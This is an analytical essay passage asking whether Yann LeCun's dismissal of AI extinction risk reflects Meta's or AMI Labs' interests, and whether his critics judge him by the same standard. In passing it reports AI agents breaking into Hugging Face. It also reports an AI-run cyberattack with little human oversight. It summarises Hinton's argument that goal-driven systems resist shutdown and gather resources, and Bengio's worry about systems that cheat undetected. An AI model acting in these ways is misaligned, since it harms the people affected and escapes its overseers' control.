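
### Who has made the charge

Journalists have usually made the charge in a sentence or two. Kahn's "probably no coincidence" is among the more careful versions, and it is about LeCun's views on regulation. Kahn did not say that Meta's strategy explained LeCun's view of extinction risk.

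PC Gamer published *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* in 2024, after LeCun told The Wall Street Journal that fears of AI were "complete B.S." The rest of the headline calls this the attitude to expect from "any company with so much skin in the AI game", but the article never argues the point. It describes LeCun's credentials respectfully, then criticizes him for ignoring other worries, such as AI's effect on artists.

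Two other publications noticed a tension between LeCun's job at Meta and his warnings about corporate power. He had said that a few companies on America's West Coast should not control AI. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* pointed out that Meta is a big West Coast company, though it guessed that he meant OpenAI. ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* mentions a letter he signed asking President Joe Biden not to let a select few corporations control AI. It says this "may sound odd" from a Meta employee, then explains that Meta had been more open than its competitors. Both publications raised something closer to inconsistency, which Meta's open releases partly answer, and neither accused him of bias.

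Politicians and campaigners have made related accusations. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told Reuters, without naming LeCun, that the signatories of the June 2023 letter had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest in this topic" and had not read the text carefully. He may have meant Meta, but the letter had three organisers from outside the company, and several signatories ran AI start-ups. Tegmark was more direct that October, when he addressed a remark about "snark and corporate lobbying" to LeCun. Lovely accused the industry as a whole, writing of SB 1047 that "AI's capitalists are defending their perceived material interests". Hinton and Bengio, in their replies to LeCun in the autumn of 2023, criticised his certainty but did not mention his salary.

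### Other explanations for the match

LeCun's opinions on regulation matched Meta's interests, but Meta's influence is only one possible reason. He may already have held those opinions when the company hired him. He came from a university, where researchers normally publish their results and often their code, and he probably preferred an employer that would let him continue.

LeCun may also have persuaded Meta to be more open. As the founding director of its AI laboratory, he had a better chance of shaping its policy than almost any other scientist there, and ITPro credits his leadership for the company's relative openness. But Zuckerberg also had business reasons for it. According to heise online, he expected an ecosystem to grow around open models, and outside developers who build on Llama can improve it at little cost to Meta.

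Opinions can determine where people work, too. Hinton left Google when he wanted to speak freely about the danger, whereas LeCun saw no danger and so had no similar reason to leave Meta. The sceptic among the three laureates could therefore have ended up inside a company, and Hinton outside, even if no employer had ever changed anyone's mind.

All of these explanations predict that LeCun and Meta would agree, so further examples of agreement cannot show which is right. Better evidence would be his views on existential risk before 2013, or his behavior when his views and Meta's interests diverged. He disagreed with the company about LLMs, and he has continued to dismiss the risk of extinction since he left.

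Some people who did not work for Meta shared LeCun's opinion of SB 1047. Ng wrote in TIME that the bill made the mistake of regulating a general technology rather than its applications. Fei-Fei Li opposed it because she expected it to devastate open-source developers. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year. But these critics were not disinterested either. Lovely points out that Li's start-up had recently received money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture-capital firm that led the campaign against the bill.

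The other explanations weaken the case against LeCun but do not defeat it, because a stake in a company can keep someone from changing a view he already held. Suppose LeCun's views were fully formed when he joined Meta. If he had come to fear in 2024 that open models could lead to extinction, saying so would have damaged the company's strategy and probably ended his career there. If he had persuaded Meta to publish its models, he would also have had to admit that he had led the company into danger. Hinton changed his mind while he had a stake in Google, which shows that people can overcome such pressure, but not that it is harmless.

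A company can also bias a debate without influencing any of its scientists, by promoting the ones whose sincere opinions suit it. Anyone who hears mainly from them will get a distorted picture of what experts think. This matters less for LeCun than for an unknown researcher, since reporters would have sought out a Turing laureate anyway.

The discount should probably be largest for LeCun's claims about regulating open models, where Meta had a direct interest and his position was closest to the company's. It should be smaller for his technical views about superintelligence. He told TIME that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that orangutans are clever but lack that desire because they are not a social species. Hinton's argument about subgoals is a reply to this. A reader can weigh that exchange without knowing who paid either man. LeCun's employer matters more when he asks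 to be trusted on his judgement alone, as when he says that people are "not stupid enough" to give untested systems unlimited power.

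## LeCun's case that his judgement is his own

LeCun supports his dismissal of extinction risk with arguments as well as his reputation. He gave four main reasons while he worked at Meta, and he was still using most of them in the autumn of 2026, months after he left.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

At a press event in 2023, LeCun called the common fear that a machine cleverer than humans would want to rule them "a projection of human nature on machines", according to BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity*.

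He explained the idea more fully in March 2024, saying in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that a desire to dominate "has to be hardwired into an intelligent system". He says that chimpanzees, baboons, wolves and humans have this desire, but that orangutans, his usual example, do not. He argues that an AI system would not be a species competing with humans, and that its developers would have every reason to make it submissive. LeCun had also told TIME that even among people, the most intelligent are mostly not the ones who want to lead.

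Hinton argues that a system working towards almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, and that people could get in its way. The system does not need to want to rule. LeCun described a similar worry to Fridman, that AI systems might eliminate people "simply because they don't care about us". He called that preposterous, but the reasons he then gave were about competition between species and the desire to dominate, so they do not answer the fear of an indifferent machine.

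### Safety through engineering and testing

LeCun's favourite comparison for AI is the jet aircraft. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it. Engineers spent decades refining airliners until they were extremely safe, and he expects AI developers to do the same. He told Fridman that "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet", so nobody had needed a general principle of jet safety or a separate group of safety specialists at General Electric.

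This argument depends on progress being gradual. LeCun expects systems about as clever as a cat or a parrot to come well before any that match a human. At each stage, developers would add guardrails and fix any that failed. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He also expected new ideas to spread too fast for anyone to get far ahead, and noted that other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. If one system went rogue, he thought people could use well-behaved systems to stop it.

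He still held this view in October 2026, when he told an audience in Seoul that developing AI would be safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. He also called an AI takeover science fiction, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), a Korean report of the event.

The obvious objection is that aircraft became safe partly through crashes. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that thousands of passengers had died in the process. After each crash, investigators could find the cause and engineers could change the design, but Hinton and Bengio are worried about a failure from which humanity could not recover.

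LeCun can answer that the early failures will happen while the systems are still weak. That is a good answer if those failures are visible and resemble the later ones. But if developers are selecting for systems that cheat without getting caught, as Bengio suspects, some early failures will go unnoticed.

The comparison also leaves out the regulators who must certify an engine before an airline can carry passengers with it. Such certification fits LeCun's view that governments may regulate finished products, but it fits less well with his statement to Fridman that AI needs no "specific provisions" for safety. In 2023 he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. That is a fair reason not to demand the details yet, but a person in 1930 could not have known that jets would turn out well either.

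The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of the argument. LeCun blamed the containment, telling Forlini that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may be right, but that would mean one of the richest AI companies in the world failed at fairly ordinary safety engineering, and his confidence depends on such companies getting much harder safety engineering right.

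### Objectives within fixed limits

LeCun's third reason is a design for a different kind of AI. In the conversation with Fridman, he agreed with critics that "LLMs are not controllable". An LLM produces its answer a piece at a time. Developers can train it to favour good answers but cannot guarantee it will never give a bad one.

In what LeCun calls objective-driven AI, the system would plan before it acted. Its world model predicts the state *f(s, a)* that would follow if it took action *a* in state *s*, and by repeating this step it can predict the result of a series of actions. The system then searches for the series whose predicted result best meets the objective its developers have set. The guardrails are part of that search, so the system should reject a plan that breaks one, however well the plan does at the task. His examples of guardrails were that the system should obey humans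 except, within limits, when this would hurt other people.

LeCun told TIME that such a system could not break its guardrails "by construction". This is true only in a narrow sense, because the system checks its predictions against the guardrails. A harmful plan can still pass if the prediction is wrong or the developers wrote the guardrail badly. LeCun accepted much of this when Fridman asked about unintended consequences. He said there would be no "silver bullet" and no mathematical proof of safety, and that people would have to correct guardrails that turned out to be wrong.

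The main reply from those who warn of AI risk is that nobody yet knows how to write objectives and limits that reliably capture what people care about. Hinton's argument about subgoals also applies most directly to planning systems, and Bengio expects the danger to grow as AI systems learn to plan further ahead. LeCun's design could well be safer than an LLM if its guardrails worked, but it could be more dangerous if they failed.

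By October 2026 LeCun sounded more relaxed about LLMs too. He said in Seoul that developers could fine-tune them, or train them further, not to give dangerous answers. That is a weaker kind of safety than he had promised for objective-driven systems, and in 2024 he had seemed to think little of it.

### The limits of LLMs

LeCun also believes that the technology behind today's alarm will never reach human-level intelligence. He gave his technical reasons in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive.

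LeCun argued that predicting text is fairly easy because there are only so many words, and a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. To understand the physical world, a system therefore has to ignore the details it cannot predict, as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. His research aims to make AI systems find such simplified descriptions for themselves.

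His second objection is that a pure LLM does not search for a solution or plan towards one. Some newer systems generate many possible answers and use another neural network to pick the best, but he regards this as a very primitive kind of search. Finally, companies pay experts to write answers that improve LLMs, but these answers can never cover every question, so a model that has seemed brilliant may fail at a basic question phrased in an unfamiliar way.

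As everyday evidence, LeCun says in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car can fully drive itself, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for slower development of the most advanced models, LeCun applied the argument to extinction at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. He replied that LLMs were too limited to lead to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

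Hinton has a higher opinion of LLMs than LeCun does, but even if LeCun is right about them, the danger would only come later, when somebody builds something better. LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day match humans in every domain, and he is trying to build such machines himself. He expects that "we will still be their boss", which Hinton and Bengio doubt.

In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI merely replays what humans already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is a large one because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage through software. A system that cannot clear a table may therefore still be dangerous on a computer network.

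### The dispute with Meta over LLMs

LeCun's case would be stronger if his opinions predated his job. He told Fridman in 2024 that people had been claiming for 12 to 15 years that human-level AI was just around the corner, and that he had known at the time they were wrong. This would date his scepticism to between 2009 and 2012, before Facebook hired him. He also told The New York Times, as Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru* reported, that he had never believed AI systems were intrinsically dangerous. But both statements are his own recollections, and the first is about how soon human-level AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

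His public criticism of LLMs is better evidence, because he made it while Meta was investing heavily in them. In 2023 he told TIME that LLMs were an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, and that the leading AI models had none of these. According to Ziare.com's *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, a Romanian account of the interview, he included Meta's own models.

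Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which LeCun called LLMs a dead end only as a route to superintelligence. But Meta was setting up a division named after superintelligence and staffing it with people who worked on LLMs, so even this narrower claim put him in conflict with the company. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, wrote that a scientist with such views "probably won't last long" at a company desperate to catch up with its competitors.

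Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) gave less weight to his dissent. It described his opinion of LLMs as "more or less consensus" by then, and argued that Meta needed good LLMs whether or not they led to superintelligence. The claim of a consensus seems too strong, since LeCun was complaining that Meta's recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". The second point is better, because a company can make a lot of money from a chatbot even if its chief scientist says chatbots will never become superintelligent.

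A larger problem with using this dispute as evidence of LeCun's independence on risk is that his opinion of LLMs, though it annoyed the people building them at Meta, was useful to the people defending their open release. If LLMs are less capable than a cat in the ways that matter, publishing them looks fairly safe.

### The Financial Times interview

In an interview the Financial Times published in January 2026, just after he had left Meta, LeCun said he was sure that many people at the company, "including perhaps Alex" (Alexandr Wang, his last boss there), would like him to stop telling the world that LLMs were a dead end. "I'm not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong," he said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He added that his integrity as a scientist would not allow it.

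LeCun was partly guessing at what his colleagues wanted, and the published accounts mention no threat or order to keep quiet. The remarks show that he would keep saying something he believed his colleagues disliked, but not how he would have responded to serious pressure.

LeCun's best-known line, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," was about who directs his research, a narrower point than the quote suggests out of context. According to Landymore's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, the interviewer had pointed out that younger colleagues did not tell LeCun what to do until Wang arrived. LeCun replied that Wang was not telling him what to do either, then said the line. By his own account, Meta had left him free to direct his own research.

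This freedom was one of the main attractions of the job. LeCun told the Financial Times that Facebook had offered him "a tabula rasa with a carte blanche", and that money was clearly not going to be a problem. He told Manyika that the way to run a research laboratory is to hire the best people, give them what they need and "get out of the way". This freedom probably made him more independent than an ordinary employee. But he could also lose it, and a researcher may want the company that funds his laboratory to do well even if nobody tells him what to do.

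LeCun also claimed some influence over Meta's policy. According to Landymore, when Zuckerberg wanted Meta to develop its own LLM after ChatGPT appeared, LeCun agreed on condition that it would be free and open source. If so, he helped create the policy he later defended, which makes it less likely that he was just repeating the company's line. Meta did not fully meet the condition at first, since it planned to give the original LLaMA only to selected researchers.

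The most damaging part of the interview was about Llama 4, which Meta had released in April 2025. Companies publish scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, so that people can compare their models. LeCun said that Meta's results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The scores therefore suggested that one model did well on every test, when Meta had picked the best version for each. LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation.

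LeCun's remark about Llama 4 was frank, given that he still hoped to do business with Meta. But he made it about nine months after the release, when he no longer had a job at Meta to lose, and The Decoder notes that the manipulation had become public almost immediately. He was also criticising other people's work, since he said he had played almost no part in Meta's LLMs after the first Llama. Llama 4's failure supported his complaint that the product teams had ignored his laboratory's new ideas and chosen what was "essentially safe and proved".

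The episode is also awkward for his argument about jets. He expects developers to make AI safe through patient testing, yet he confirmed that his own employer had published misleading test results to make a model look better.

LeCun's willingness to contradict Meta about research strategy is well established, but he is not known to have openly broken with the company over regulation or the dangers of AI. He could have shown his independence on those issues by supporting a safety rule that Meta opposed, or by saying that the company should not release a particular model. He may have come closest when he told Fridman that LLMs are not controllable, while Meta was releasing its own for free. A supporter of stricter rules could have used that remark against Llama. But LeCun wanted to replace LLMs with a better kind of system and did not suggest that Meta should stop publishing them.

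This silence is weak evidence against him, because an employee who agrees with a company has no reason to break with it. His dispute about LLMs makes it very unlikely that he said whatever Meta wanted, but it is much weaker evidence about whether he would have spoken up if he had come to fear its models.

### Motives inside Meta

LeCun admitted to TIME that his job coloured his opinion. He also said that outsiders misjudged the motives at Meta, and that people there made mistakes and could not always foresee side effects but were "trying to do the right thing".

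An insider knows things that outsiders do not, but he is also likely to think well of colleagues he sees every day and to judge the company by its own measures. In the same interview, LeCun defended Facebook's record on hate speech by saying that automatic detection had risen from about 25 per cent five years earlier to 95 per cent in the previous year. He was probably using Meta's figure for the share of removed hate speech that its software had found before any user reported it, which leaves out hate speech that Meta never removed.

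LeCun's account of Meta was less flattering by January 2026. He told the Financial Times about manipulated results, product teams that avoided risk and an angry chief executive who had lost confidence in his staff. He didn't mention anyone at Meta playing down a danger to protect the company in either account, but he thought the danger was imaginary and might not have noticed if someone had played it down.

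## Whether critics of the warners' interests apply the same standard to LeCun

Hinton and Bengio, who warn about AI risk, have also faced questions about their motives, as have the company heads who share their concern. Critics suggest that such people gain money, standing or protection from competitors when the public fears AI. A critic who applies the same standard to everyone would count similar interests against both sides. For example, someone who distrusts Bengio because donors pay for his research should have a similar doubt about LeCun, whose research Meta paid for.

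The appropriate comparison depends on whom the critic has accused. If a critic says Altman wants laws that would burden OpenAI's competitors, the natural comparison is with Zuckerberg, who wanted to avoid laws that would burden Meta, and LeCun is relevant only as one of Meta's executives. If a critic accuses Hinton or Bengio, LeCun is the closest comparison. Many critics accuse only companies, and for them, omitting LeCun is little evidence of a double standard.

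### Marc Andreessen

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay of nearly 7,000 words urging people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). He divided the people who demand AI rules into two groups, named after supporters of American Prohibition in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believe that a new law will prevent a disaster, while "bootleggers" expect to profit from it, as smugglers did when legal sellers of alcohol had to close. Kahn noted that Andreessen borrowed the comparison from the economic historian Bruce Yandle.

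In Andreessen's account, the Bootleggers of AI are company heads who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors, and he thought they usually win. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), he called them "cynical operators" and the Baptists "naive ideologues". That autumn, LeCun described Hinton and Bengio much as Andreessen had described the Baptists, saying they were inadvertently helping companies that wanted to ban open models.

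Andreessen went further than LeCun. He wrote on the website of his firm, a16z, that a cynic would suspect some apparent Baptists of also being Bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. He did not name Hinton or Bengio in that passage, but both had university posts. A university salary gives little incentive to warn of extinction, since a professor with tenure normally earns the same whatever he thinks about the risk. If it is treated as a conflict of interest anyway, the same applies to LeCun's salary from NYU, and much more strongly to his salary from Meta.

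Andreessen does not seem to have commented on LeCun's ties to Meta. He was badly placed to do so, because he sat on Meta's board when he wrote the essay. His firm also invests in AI start-ups. A writer at Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, said sarcastically that Andreessen "clearly has no ulterior motives" and that readers should forget what his message would do for the value of AI companies.

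Andreessen wrote that he would not normally question motives, but that he would make an exception because he considered the Baptists' position so extreme and unscientific. He complained that they could not say what evidence would prove them wrong. That is a fair complaint about some warnings, but LeCun's belief that people will stay in charge of superintelligent machines is just as hard to test before anyone has built one. If making an untestable claim is reason enough to question someone's motives, then LeCun's are open to question too.

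### Andrew Ng and David Sacks

Ng directed his October 2023 accusation, which Hinton answered, at large technology companies. According to VentureBeat, he repeated it in his newsletter, writing that his greatest fear was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let lobbyists win rules that suppress open source. He did not accuse Hinton or Bengio of seeking personal gain. The test of whether he applied the same standard to LeCun is therefore whether he recognised that a company can also profit from playing down a risk.

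Ng is not known to have commented on that point or on LeCun's job. He blamed companies that would rather not compete with open source, which almost by definition excludes Meta, because Meta was publishing its models. Ng also had a stake in open source, since his firm AI Fund helps start AI companies, and free models make a new company cheaper to run.

Ng could reply that Meta's interest was harmless because it matched the public's. If open models benefit nearly everyone, a company's profit from publishing them is no reason to suspect it. But this reply assumes that the models are safe to publish, which Hinton and Bengio dispute.

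David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* set his remark beside a similar one by LeCun. Sacks was accusing a company, not Hinton or Bengio, and no known statement by him addresses LeCun's ties. A fairer test for a government adviser would be whether he is as suspicious of Meta's lobbying against AI rules as he is of Anthropic's lobbying for them.

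### Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, focuses on donors, arguing that money from effective altruists built up many of the organisations that warn of extinction. Her criticism applies to Bengio more directly than Ng's or Sacks's because Coefficient Giving, one of LawZero's backers, has roots in that movement. It is unclear what she has said about LeCun's employer or his company.

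The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard promises of superhuman AI and warnings about it as two forms of hype, and they make fun of both on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In the podcast's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they looked for the motives behind recent essays by Altman, Bill Gates and Zuckerberg. They were therefore willing to question the motives of Meta's head, although LeCun had left the company by then. Their opinion of LeCun's own ties is unclear.

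### Former ethics researchers at Google

When Hinton left Google in 2023, some of the angriest reactions came from people who thought he had spoken up too late. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they published a paper arguing that LLMs entrenched social inequalities, partly because companies put size ahead of safety. Both say Google then forced them out. According to TIME, Google said it had fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct and that Gebru had resigned.

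Mitchell told the Associated Press, in an article Fortune carried, that she was upset with Hinton for not speaking out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. She called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". Daily Dot collected similar reactions, including a complaint that Hinton was raising "the very same" concerns over which Google had silenced Gebru and her colleagues. The complaint overstates the similarity, because Gebru's team wrote mainly about harm LLMs were already doing, while Hinton most feared loss of control. Rolling Stone India said his interview with The New York Times sped up a trend of powerful men turning against technology they had just released.

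Mitchell's complaint was that Hinton kept quiet while Google employed him and spoke out once he had less to lose, not that he was warning for money. The complaint is reasonable, and it supports the general suspicion that a job at an AI company discourages criticism. Applying the same standard to LeCun means asking whether, in his twelve years at Meta, he spoke about the harm its products did. He defended Meta's record on hate speech in his TIME interview, so he would probably look worse than Hinton by this standard. Mitchell does not seem to have made the comparison. When she criticised Hinton, she already worked for Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models openly, so she had a commercial tie to LeCun's side of the argument about open models.

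Gebru had clashed with LeCun in 2020, when he worked for Facebook. They argued about PULSE, a program that turned blurred photographs into sharp faces and had turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man's face. LeCun blamed the program's training data. Gebru thought this too narrow, because fairness is also about society, and she pointed out that he was president of a conference where a keynote speaker had made a similar point that year. VentureBeat reported that LeCun replied in a 17-part thread, saying he had meant only that data explained PULSE's result, not that data alone makes AI systems biased.

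Gebru criticised LeCun, but she does not seem to have blamed Facebook's influence for his opinion. She and Mitchell seem fairly consistent, since they criticised both men for what they had overlooked rather than for their earnings.

### LeCun's charges about Amodei and effective altruism

LeCun has questioned other people's motives more often than most of his critics have questioned his. His main target since 2025 has been Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He has usually been gentler with his fellow laureates. In June 2023, he suspected the companies behind licensing proposals of regulatory capture but thought Hinton and Bengio were perhaps guilty only of "a failure of imagination", in Kahn's summary.

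While still at Meta, LeCun wrote on Threads that Amodei was a "doomer" who still worked on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. LeCun thought this meant that Amodei either was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he could handle such technology. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reported the exchange.

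LeCun had noticed a real tension, which is a better reason for suspicion than a salary alone. But someone who expects others to build a dangerous machine anyway may sincerely want a careful company to build it first, which may well be arrogant but is not dishonest or corrupt.

In November 2025, shortly before he left Meta, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models. Anthropic had just described a large cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight, and US Senator Chris Murphy had called for tougher regulation. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the attack it described no longer seems far-fetched, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

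In April 2026 LeCun attacked Amodei's prediction that AI could soon replace many entry-level office workers. He told his followers, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic," and recommended labour economists instead. He applied the same standard of expertise to everyone, including himself, but he left himself out when he questioned motives. In a reply to a comment, he wrote that people like Amodei were deluded or had a vested interest in "magnifying the impact of their work", according to Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*.

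A start-up founder has that interest too. Two months later, LeCun said at the VivaTech conference that AMI Labs' approach could be "a complete change of the blueprints of intelligent systems", as Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reported. He also joked that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", alluding to a phrase of Amodei's.

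In September, at Sciences Po, LeCun said that warnings like Amodei's served partly to make the speaker appear ethical. He mentioned that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had helped finance Anthropic. He thought this connection to effective altruism explained some of what AI leaders say about danger, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

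LeCun went into more detail in his October interview with Forlini. His remark that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" was about effective altruism, which he called "super toxic". He said that Amodei was "totally into it" and "completely deluded". As evidence of Amodei's involvement, he cited the marriage of Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

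The marriage makes it likely that Amodei knows the movement well, but it does not show that he profits from its beliefs. LeCun's word "agenda" can mean a conviction or a stake, and only a stake is a conflict of interest. If strong convictions disqualified a speaker, LeCun's long campaign for open AI would disqualify him too.

LeCun also said that some effective altruists in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia" and that people were apparently "having mental issues". Forlini noted a Financial Times report that staff at several laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. Their distress may distort their judgement, as LeCun thinks, but it is strong evidence that they mean what they say.

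The commercial part of the charge was about regulatory capture, which LeCun said worried him more than extinction, according to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026). As Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an Argentine column about the interview, describes it, leaders first spread panic and then ask Congress to step in, and the resulting laws suffocate small start-ups and open-source code. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so Amodei had an unusually large stake in how investors saw its future. Rules that kept out competitors could make its shares more valuable.

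But Amodei had also called for the most advanced AI to develop more slowly, which is an odd message for a company that wants investors to expect rapid growth. LeCun called talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and thought it bad for the whole industry. If so, Anthropic's warnings hurt Anthropic too. The warnings could still have served its interests if public fear hurts every AI company but the new rules hurt small ones more. LeCun would then need to show that Anthropic gained more than it lost, and he does not seem to have tried.

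Perfil's columnist reported that LeCun also called Amodei "honest", and observed that someone can have both sincere convictions and a business interest. LeCun himself took this view of some executives in 2023. It is more plausible than the idea that Amodei invented the danger, but it shifts the complaint to the effects of Amodei's proposals, which people can debate without settling what he privately wants.

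The blogger thezvi raises a different objection in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He points out that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, naming Anthropic in particular, and argues that a company using fear to win favourable laws would not silence the people most able to spread it. The argument has some force, especially since worried employees keep resigning to talk. It is not decisive, because a company might want its chief executive to give one carefully worded warning but also want to stop hundreds of engineers from giving their own.

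LeCun does not seem to have mentioned his own company's interest when he made these charges in October. De Agostini's account moves from LeCun's complaint about regulatory capture to AMI Labs' technology without LeCun acknowledging that the two are connected. Yet AMI Labs is a young company that strict rules might burden, and it competes with Anthropic for investors and researchers. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, pointed out that AMI Labs was building world models for industry.

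LeCun's criticism of competitors is sometimes openly commercial. In June 2026 he told CNBC that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices and cut costs or there would be "a big bubble explosion", and that reliable AI agents would have to wait for world models. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* noted that his company, AMI Labs, was betting on world models. LeCun may be right about the bubble, but he was recommending the product his company is trying to develop. He was more candid in 2023, when he told TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion.

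### The critics compared

A critic marked "no statement found" may still have commented, because a passing remark in a podcast or a deleted post is hard to find.

| Critic | Whom the critic accused | Alleged stake or failing | On LeCun's ties to Meta or AMI Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Company heads; also academics and activists as a group | Profit from regulation; pay for attacking AI | No statement found |
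| Andrew Ng | Large technology companies and lobbyists | Less competition from open source | No statement found |
| David Sacks | Anthropic | Regulatory capture | No statement found |
| Nirit Weiss-Blatt | Organisations that warn of extinction, and their donors | Money from effective altruists | Unclear |
| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Altman, Gates and Zuckerberg | Motives behind claims about superhuman AI | Unclear |
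| Margaret Mitchell | Hinton | Silence about present harms while at Google | No statement found |
| Timnit Gebru | LeCun | Too narrow an explanation of bias | No statement found |
| Yann LeCun | Amodei, Altman and effective altruists | Regulatory capture, vested interests, ideology | Said in 2023 that Meta coloured his opinion; no statement found on AMI Labs' interest |

Hardly anyone in the table claims that Hinton or Bengio warns of extinction for personal gain. Andreessen hints at this motive for academics in general, and Weiss-Blatt's criticism could extend to Bengio through his donors. The clearest double standards are therefore LeCun's own and that of Andreessen, who treated a university salary as suspicious while helping to oversee the company that paid LeCun.

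### Reasons for treating LeCun differently

A defender of these critics could say that LeCun's interest was already public. His job title was Meta's chief AI scientist, so anyone who read it could discount his opinion, whereas it takes some effort to find out who funds a nonprofit or which start-ups a retired professor has invested in. This is a good reason for journalists to spend more time on obscure ties than on well-known ones.

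LeCun's title named Meta, but that does not explain why critics accuse him of self-interest less, because Amodei's title names Anthropic just as plainly and critics often accuse him. Readers who knew that LeCun worked for Meta might also have missed more important facts, that a licensing law could stop the company from publishing its models and that he probably held shares in it.

Another defence is that people who ask for new laws carry the burden of proof. A law restricts everyone, including those who have done nothing wrong, so its supporters should have to show that it is necessary. Many people accept this principle, and under it Hinton and Bengio had more to prove about SB 1047 than LeCun did. But it is a rule about evidence, so a weak argument for a law should fail even if the speaker has no stake, and the rule gives no reason to examine only one side's income.

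The burden of proof can also fall on the people who build a technology, as it does on the makers of jets, LeCun's favourite comparison. The two sides disagree about whether AI developers should have to prove a model safe before they release it, so neither can assume the answer.

The best defence starts from the difference between opposing a rule and seeking one. A company that obtains a rule can use state power against its competitors and may be protected for decades, while one that defeats a rule leaves its competitors as free as itself. Economists have good reason to worry about lobbying for rules, which is the kind that Andreessen, Ng and Sacks describe.

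Still, the absence of a rule can also benefit one company more than another. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 spared Meta the bill's audits and its duties over copied models. That helped Meta more than it helped a competitor that kept its models on its own computers. And if a published model did cause a disaster, most of the harm would fall on people who had no share in the profits.

Andreessen's Prohibition analogy leaves out the brewers and distillers, who opposed the ban because it would close their businesses. Their interest was as obvious as any bootlegger's, and Meta was in roughly their position in 2023. They may have been right to oppose the ban, since many historians think Prohibition did more harm than good, but a legislator in 1919 would still have been foolish to ignore their stake when they testified.

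LeCun's remark about people who call AI dangerous and keep building it is another reason to treat some of them differently. He builds AI and says it is safe, so his words and actions agree. Amodei's are harder to reconcile, and it is fair to ask him why. But Bengio is trying to build systems without goals of their own, which fits his warnings, and Hinton gave up his job at Google. The remark supports more scrutiny of some company heads and of Hinton's investment in Discovery Loop, but not less scrutiny of LeCun, because someone with a stake in AI would also find it convenient to believe that AI is safe.

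### The test turned round

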